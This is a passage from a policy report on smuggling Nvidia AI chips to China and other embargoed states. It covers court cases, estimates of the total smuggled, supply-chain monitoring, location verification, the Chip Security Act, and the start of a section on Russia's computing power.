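| Supermicro-linked, New York | $2.5 billion of servers | Allegedly at least $510 million worth | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |
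| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of chips | About 1,800 chips | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
| Florida | $3.9 million of chips and computers | Allegedly 400 older chips | Four people charged |
| Thailand orders, Georgia | 1,250 servers | None | Three people charged by complaint |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers | Allegedly 74 servers | Nine people charged |
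| Greg Lui, California | More than $300 million of servers | Allegedly all of it | One man indicted |

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the March 2026 indictment, a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of what was smuggled, but it covers everything the company bought. Prosecutors give a value for the servers sent to China only for a period of about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say it was at least $510 million. They also say that "most" of the servers ordered ended up in China, so the total would be between $1.25 billion and $2.5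 billion if prosecutors are right.

Ting-Wei Sun, a Supermicro contractor and one of three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Steven Chang remains at large. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*), so a trial may establish how much equipment reached China. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave and stopped working with Sun (Supermicro, 2026). Prosecutors say the group used false documents and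 dummy servers to deceive the company's compliance staff.

Operation Gatekeeper is a better guide to how many smuggled chips reach China. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu had agreed to buy over 7,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on his plea deal. Agents stopped one shipment in Atlanta and later removed others from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers thought the New Jersey chips had been stolen and paid a $1 million ransom into a government bank account, The Wire China reports.

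Neither of the Thailand orders was delivered. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the defendants ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a Thai company, and paid over $20 million towards them. The chipmaker could not verify the buyer, and the sale fell through, as did a second order, for 500 servers, the following spring. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities.

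Prosecutors in Florida say four Americans shipped 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that law enforcement stopped two further attempts to send ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. 3DTested reports in *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* that the whole case was worth about $3.89 million.

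In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. Prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". The case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

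On 1 October, American agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer dealer near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. According to the indictment, as described in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months of 2024. Lui had not been convicted by early December.

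Khan's customers found large orders much harder to hide than small ones, but the chip cases don't fit that pattern well. In the Supermicro case, a single buyer received billions of dollars' worth of servers over two years, while the Florida group lost two of its shipments after getting 400 chips through. One likely reason is that many legitimate cloud companies order thousands of AI chips at a time, whereas very few buyers have a legitimate use for 10,000 centrifuges. The comparison may mislead, though, because it covers only the schemes that investigators caught.

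Senior insiders may also have helped. The accused include a co-founder of Supermicro and a manager at Nvidia, who would both know how their companies check customers. In a November 2026 letter, 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia itself kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is a defendant in the New York case.

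### Trade records and Megaspeed

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit in Washington, looked for smuggling in public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

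These sums are tiny compared with those in the court cases. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that a document named explicitly. The university purchases are better evidence of who wants the chips than of how large the trade is. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, and purchases this small would suit research groups rather than developers of frontier models.

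C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Bloomberg and The New York Times have called Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, and thinks some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of this hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for.

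A gap of 50,000 chips is large enough to need explaining, but the explanation could be innocent. The missing hardware could be in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have sold it to buyers who were allowed to have it. Serving Chinese customers from data centres abroad would not be smuggling either, because American rules generally let them rent compute outside China. The suspicions come from journalists and researchers, and Megaspeed appears to be a different company from the one in the Supermicro indictment.

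CBS News found that several Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these deals were illegal, because that depends on where the chips went next.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from the cases and sellers they know about. Three estimates are public:

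| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Range (90 per cent) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | About a sixth |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third |

The earliest estimate is from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000. (The table gives a lower figure because it uses Epoch AI's conversion to H100 equivalents, and some of the chips were older than the H100.) CNAS modelled two routes, one through small resellers and one through cloud companies that order in bulk and pass some of the chips on. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces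 and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listings data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers may be offering the same chips.

Epoch AI works out the total in two ways and blends the results. One starts from chips leaving the lawful trade:

total ≈ (chips in known cases × share that really reached China) ÷ (share of smuggling that comes to light).

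The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then multiplies it by four because it assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes known. Its middle estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation starts from the black market inside China:

total ≈ (number of vendors × chips sold by each) ÷ (share of smuggled chips that pass through vendors).

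For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through them. Taking 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges in proportional terms, gives

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips,

which is close to CNAS's figure. Adding 2025, when Blackwell chips became common, raises the total to about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

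The two calculations agree fairly well, but both are fragile. About nine tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's known cases comes from two sources, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). Sun's guilty plea, which came after Epoch AI published its estimate, makes the Supermicro case more credible. The Megaspeed case could turn out not to involve smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for that.

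The detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips. The true number of smuggled chips would be ten times the known number if a tenth of smuggling is detected, but only 1.25 times if four fifths is. Lui's case is slight evidence that detection is far from complete, because the alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024 but became public only in October 2026, too late for Epoch AI's list. At about $25,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 12,000 chips, or about 4 per cent of the known total.

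The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst built on CNAS's model to project a figure for 2025 and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the vendor calculation.

Customs data provide a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or about half as many at the highest black-market prices Epoch AI considers. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. But if most of the gap is smuggling, this one route would account for an eighth to a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate, which makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

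Estimates of the smuggled share of China's compute differ partly because they use different totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including what Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. Epoch AI's figures, which exclude rented compute, imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories. Across Epoch's range of smuggling estimates, smuggled chips would then make up between a fifth and more than half of China's total.

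Smuggling was therefore probably an important source of compute for China, but not the main one. It may also have supplied the best chips, because Chinese buyers had no other way to get Blackwells. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed senior American official said DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwells.

### Compared with a frontier data centre

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, the largest in operation in November 2026, would hold about 930,000. It probably holds more, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. The table compares several smuggled quantities with the estimate for New Carlisle and shows how long each would take to repeat Grok 4's training run, under the same assumptions as before.

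| Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents | Share of New Carlisle | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida case | 126 | 0.01 per cent | 360 years |
| Gatekeeper chips that arrived | 1,776 | 0.2 per cent | 25 years |
| Three weeks of the Supermicro case | About 29,000 | 3 per cent | 19 months |
| Epoch AI's total for China | 660,000 | 71 per cent | 25 days |

All the chips smuggled into China, the world's second-largest economy, by the end of 2025 would thus fill about two thirds or three quarters of one American site. The 25-day figure is also unrealistic, because the chips went to many different owners and a training run needs them wired together in one place, or at most a few. Lawful production is growing much faster than smuggling ever has. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google, according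 to Epoch AI. That is three times the middle estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025.

Even the small smuggling cases involved enough chips to run a finished model. The 1,776 Gatekeeper chips could hold about 55 copies of a two-terabyte model, and the 400 older chips in the Florida case could hold several. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply a frontier cluster, but that such quantities may be going to research institutions or military users who need fewer chips. A smaller state running a stolen model would also need fewer chips than a frontier cluster requires.

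### What carries over to a smaller state

In Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, an H100-equivalent cost about $18,000 from the manufacturer, and black-market prices may be 1.5 to 2 times that. At black-market prices, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $270 million to $350 million, which many governments could afford. Matching Epoch AI's total for China would cost perhaps $18 billion to $23 billion, which very few governments could afford. In China, the cost was spread over many companies that expected to earn it back.

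Chinese buyers mostly added smuggled chips to an existing industry. China had domestically made chips, nearly $18 billion worth of lawfully imported H20s, and companies that build data centres. A buyer in Shenzhen with 200 smuggled chips could install them in an existing data centre. A state with little of this would have to construct a building and arrange power and cooling while the chips lost value in storage, much as Libya's centrifuge parts sat in their crates.

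Nvidia does not service or repair restricted products, and its spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it has an interest in making smuggling look futile. If DeepSeek did train on Blackwells, the claim is too strong. China has many engineers who learned on Nvidia hardware that their employers bought legally, so a Chinese buyer can probably manage without Nvidia's support. A smaller state would have more trouble with broken servers, as East Germany did with its embargoed machines, though a state with enough money could buy spares at the start.

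Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling banned chips in China in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to. One vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. With so many customers, traders have reason to start selling without instructions from the state. CNAS calculates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than twice the yearly enforcement budget of the American agency that polices chip exports. A small country whose only buyer was its government would attract far fewer traders and would have to organise much of the buying itself.

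But a small buyer might attract less attention. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export enforcement, told Gerut that the American government's top priority is "anything with a China nexus". Existing brokers may also be willing to serve other customers. The Justice Department says Hsu's chips went to China, Hong Kong "and other destinations", without naming the other destinations.

Scaling China's total by economic output gives a crude estimate for smaller states. A state with a fortieth of China's output would have got about 16,500 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Those chips could hold around 500 copies of a two-terabyte model, but would take almost three years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The estimate is probably too high for a typical state, because most have fewer brokers and data centres for their size than China does. It could be too low for a government that made chips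 a national priority and, unlike China's scattered buyers, concentrated everything it bought in one place.

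## Monitoring the chip supply chain

A state that bought embargoed AI chips would have to hide the purchase from chipmakers, shippers and several governments. Someone would probably notice a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, if only because of the building and power it needs. But a few hundred chips, enough to run a stolen model, could easily escape attention.

The United States aimed its chip controls mainly at China, but they also cover smaller states. They restrict sales to more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

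### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Other companies build the chips into servers, often in Asia as well, and sell them to cloud companies or resellers. A chip can therefore reach its final owner without entering the United States. The United States still claims legal authority over the chip because it contains American technology, so the rules cover resale between foreign countries as well as exports from America.

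| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and factory | How many chips exist, and their serial numbers | Who owns a chip after the first few sales |
| Server maker | Who ordered the servers, and the delivery address | Whether the buyer keeps them |
| Reseller | The next buyer | Anyone after that |
| Customs | The declared contents, value and destination | Whether the declaration is true, unless officers open the crate |
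| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Licence applications, export filings and tips from companies | Foreign resales for which nobody sought a licence |
| Host government | Imports, building permits and grid connections | What the chips are doing |
| Cloud operator | Customers' accounts and how much they use | Who is behind a customer's company |

Monitoring is easiest at the two ends of this chain. A few companies know about every chip when it leaves the factory, and the chips need power once they are in use. The resellers in between are harder to monitor because they are numerous and sometimes short-lived. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally before they are smuggled onward. Investigators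 may find that the company no longer exists.

### Licences and on-site checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. An exporter has to name the buyer, the final user and the purpose, and often supplies an end-user statement, in which the buyer promises not to pass the goods on. BIS can then refuse the licence, approve it or attach conditions.

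Three decisions in 2026 changed who needs a licence and how easily they can get one:

- *January.* BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse such applications, but now considers each one separately.
- *May.* BIS (2026) confirmed that a buyer needs a licence if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in an embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. A subsidiary in Malaysia of an Iranian company would therefore need one.
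- *November.* A new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get one, Johnson reports. Data centres and exporters must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

The November rule probably matters most to a smaller state, because its brokers would likely use the same trading hubs as China's. But licence applications can contain false information, so BIS also sends officers to visit buyers, either before it grants a licence or after delivery. The officers need the host government's consent. Since 2022, BIS has put companies on a restricted list if their government keeps blocking visits, which gives the companies a reason to press their government to allow them.

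Officers don't have to check every chip. If a share *f* of a buyer's chips is missing and an officer asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance of discovering the gap is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of a buyer's chips were missing, checking a random sample of 60 would reveal the problem about 95 per cent of the time, whether the buyer had bought 2,000 chips or 200,000. Sampling makes inspections quicker, but an inspector still has to travel to the site.

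BIS employs around 600 people, only about a dozen of whom are export control officers stationed abroad, and it polices exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was $191 million, which Congress has since raised. In the Supermicro case alone, prosecutors say servers worth more than two and a half times the 2024 budget reached China in about three weeks.

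### How location verification works

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two is there because the message has to go out and come back.

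If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. In practice it would be much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. Such delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so a slow reply is little help in locating it. Using several servers narrows down the area.

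The reply also has to come from the right chip. Modern AI chips can confirm their identity by signing a message with a cryptographic key they hold. Transformer explains that satellite navigation is less suitable for locating chips because its signals don't get through the walls of data centres.

Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the policy, gives a median error of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) quotes a figure of 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either is usually enough to identify a country, but Singapore is less than 20 miles from data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. CSET also points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it, since a customer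 on another continent can rent it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad so that exporters could detect diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that control their own chips, and response-time checks through trusted servers among the mechanisms. The Commerce Department could choose among them. According to CSIS, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion.

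The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Support had grown in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

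Scott approved two other bills at the same time. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips.

A bill much stricter than the Chip Security Act may follow. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wants advanced chips to require an operating licence that a system would check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

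Even if the Act passes, it may take a while to work. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 bill. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. This criticism is fair, because the sampling calculation above assumes that a buyer can't prepare for the visit.

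### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Faisal reports, he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The software can verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that staff would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

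Voltgrid News points out that the commitment is hard to assess because Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The 100,000 chips are probably at most a few per cent of the advanced chips Nvidia has sold. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and newer chips, so it would not help find the many H100s already in circulation.

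A chip seller can act faster than a legislature, and it can refuse to supply a customer without proving anything in court. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. A seller's incentives are mixed, though, because it loses revenue when it turns customers away.

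### Objections to tracking chips

The software and servers would be cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of under a million dollars for the software update and $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The larger sum would buy about 400 H100s. The delay to honest customers is a bigger burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was complaining about the November licensing rule, and he would accept Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval. Location checks could save some buyers time if BIS granted quicker licences to those who accepted them.

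In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A small team has demonstrated the response-time method on individual H100s, but no one has shown that it works on millions of chips in many countries.

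Nvidia argues that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of the same name by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says in reply that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's function. Checking a chip's location by its response time also doesn't reveal the data it is processing. But a foreign ministry might not want the American government to know how many chips it has and where they are, even if nobody can switch them off. The bill partly addresses this by leaving the checks to companies and allowing audits for data centres that stay offline for security.

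Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. Supporters of location checks reply that this would be difficult. A state intelligence service might manage it, so the checks seem better suited to catching commercial smugglers than governments. They would still help against a government that relied on commercial smugglers for chips.

Buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to China's Huawei. Beijing has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, argues against adding chip measures that could harm the American industry. The main reply is that Chinese chips are scarcer and less capable, and that China needs most of them itself, though this reply will weaken if Chinese production grows. Supporters of tracking, including Tao Burga of the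 Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argue that it could let America sell chips more widely (Semiconductor Engineering, *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*).

### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

The host countries can do things that BIS can't, such as searching a warehouse. Their rules differ:

- Malaysia began to require a permit in July 2025 for exporting, transshipping or passing on advanced American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice.
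- Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls as such, but it prosecutes people who deceive suppliers. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted chips.
- Taiwan requires permits for a list of strategic high-technology goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the companies that its exporters can't supply without permission. Prosecutors there have since brought the Keelung case.

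These governments have reason to cooperate, because they want to keep buying American chips, but they also profit from the trade. Malaysia and Singapore have attracted heavy investment in data centres, and neither wants to frighten customers away. West Germany was in a similar position when Pakistan was buying centrifuge equipment there. The November rule makes weak enforcement riskier for Malaysia and Singapore, since American officials can now hold up their chip supplies. It may also cause resentment, and Rudometkin worries that it could end up "vilifying an entire region".

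Brokers could move to countries without such rules, and a smaller state may have friendly neighbours that the big smuggling networks have never needed to use. BIS can add countries to its list, but usually only after chips have gone missing.

### How diversions come to light

Most known diversions ran for months before anyone stopped them, and the public learned of them even later. The Supermicro purchases lasted about two years, and Lui was arrested about two years after the alleged shipments ended.

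Several kinds of evidence exposed the known cases. Nvidia and Supermicro reported the suspicious orders for Thailand, and journalists compared Megaspeed's imports with the chips at its sites. CSIS writes that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. That came to light in 2024 after TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor. If a government used its chips only in its own buildings, outsiders would have no product to examine, so suppliers and informants would matter more.

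Criminal charges, if courts confirm them, show only the minimum amount of smuggling. Prosecutors need a named suspect, admissible evidence and some prospect of an arrest, and many buyers and brokers live abroad. Delay also hides a lot of smuggling. If the total number of smuggled chips doubled every year and every case became public exactly two years later, the public record would show only a quarter of the total. Epoch AI also assumes that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which doesn't necessarily mean that investigators never find most cases.

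Nearly all the public cases concern China, which American investigators watch most closely, so they are weak evidence about how quickly anyone would notice a smaller state's purchases.

### Why a training cluster is hard to hide

At OpenAI's ratio of about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 110 megawatts, roughly a seventh of what San Diego uses. A smaller state would probably need new power lines, a substation or its own generators. If it used ordinary eight-chip servers, it would have to import about 12,500 of them, weighing about 1,600 tonnes in total. Construction would take many months and be visible to satellites.

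Cooling equipment is especially revealing because nearly all the power that goes into a chip turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outdoors. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly from the number and size of its cooling fans. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists other ways to find an undeclared data centre without the host's cooperation, including energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. An observer who combined several of these would have a good chance of finding a large site.

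An inference cluster needs far fewer chips, and far less power and cooling, than a training cluster. The 32 chips that can hold one copy of a two-terabyte model fit in four servers and draw about 40 kilowatts. Three hundred chips would use roughly as much power as a large supermarket. Their cooling equipment would look like that of many other buildings, and a state could put the chips in a data centre it already had.

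| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an outside observer would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40 kilowatts | Nothing unusual |
| 300 | 0.3 to 0.4 megawatts | Nothing unusual |
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | A data centre, though not what it is for |
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | A very large site with its own power supply |

The middle of this range is the hardest to assess. Overhead photographs can show an 11-megawatt site, but thousands of ordinary data centres are that size, and the photographs don't show whose chips are inside or how they got there. North Korea's 2,000 centrifuges went unnoticed in a complex that analysts were watching closely. A hall with 2,000 AI chips would need only about two megawatts, so it might go unnoticed too.

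Finding a large training cluster would not necessarily stop it. American officials knew about Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta years before it produced enough uranium for a bomb. But a cluster needs spare parts and, within a few years, a new generation of chips, so suppliers who knew about it could still slow it considerably.

### Chips compared with uranium and centrifuges

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods at the factory and harder to control after that.

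| | AI chips | Uranium | Centrifuge parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A handful of designers, with TSMC making most advanced chips | Mines in many countries | Hundreds of companies, in Pakistan's case |
| Lawful trade | Millions of chips a year | Large, but with few licensed users | Small for complete machines, large for dual-use parts |
| Useful life | A few years at the frontier | Effectively unlimited | Decades |
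| International inspectors | None | The IAEA | The IAEA, mainly at declared plants |

The biggest advantage in monitoring advanced chips is that they have few suppliers. Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium and failed because it turned out to be common. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and East Germany's experience suggests that a smaller state would not get far by making its own. It also helps that smuggled chips fall behind the frontier within a few years, though they can still run models, whereas uranium that inspectors lose track of stays dangerous indefinitely.

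The biggest disadvantage in monitoring chips is the volume of lawful trade. The IAEA organises its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The equivalent for chips depends on the aim. A training cluster might require 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the more than 15 million sold by early 2026. Holding one copy of a stolen model might require 32, or about 0.0002 per cent. Inspectors who could account for 99.9 per cent of those chips would still lose track of 15,000, far too few to train a frontier model in reasonable time but enough to hold more than 450 copies of one.

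No international body inspects chips the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material. Most countries have agreed by treaty to those inspections, and the agency's staff can compare a state's records with what they find. Iran hid its work from the IAEA for years and North Korea expelled its inspectors, but no single government controls the agency. Chip controls rest mostly on American law, and the American government can loosen them whenever its priorities change, as it did for the H200. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the American government cares about restricting China's access to chips. A smaller state under embargo has less hope of having controls loosened, because few American companies would lobby for the right to sell to it.

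## Computing power in Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Russia, Iran and North Korea are all under American chip embargoes, and none of them is close to frontier AI. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is wealthy and buys chips under American licences, but it has not produced a frontier model either. The embargoes have clearly held Russia back, but lifting them would probably make it a strong second-tier developer rather than a rival to the leading American labs.

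| | Known AI chips | Power | Domestic models | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 3,800 at Yandex (2021), perhaps 9,000 at Sber (early 2025) | 2.6 gigawatts of data centres (April 2024) | GigaChat, YandexGPT | Roughly a year (September 2026) |
| Iran | No reliable count | Summer shortages across the country | Persian versions of foreign open models | Unknown |
| North Korea | Older gaming cards, number unknown | About 3 gigawatts for the whole country | None released | Unknown |
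| UAE | Licences for about 110,000 H100-equivalents (November 2025) | Five-gigawatt campus planned | Falcon, K2 | Under a year in 2023, probably longer by late 2025 |

Most of the detailed evidence is about Russia, whose companies sell AI services to the public.

### Russia's chips

Yandex, Russia's main search company, had three supercomputers for AI before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips in the largest, Chervonenkis, and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) lists 1,096 in the second. The third, Galushkin, has about 1,100. Chervonenkis ranked 19th among the world's publicly listed supercomputers in November 2021. Together, the three machines have the computing power of about 1,200 Nvidia H100 chips. On the assumptions used earlier, they would need 38 years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

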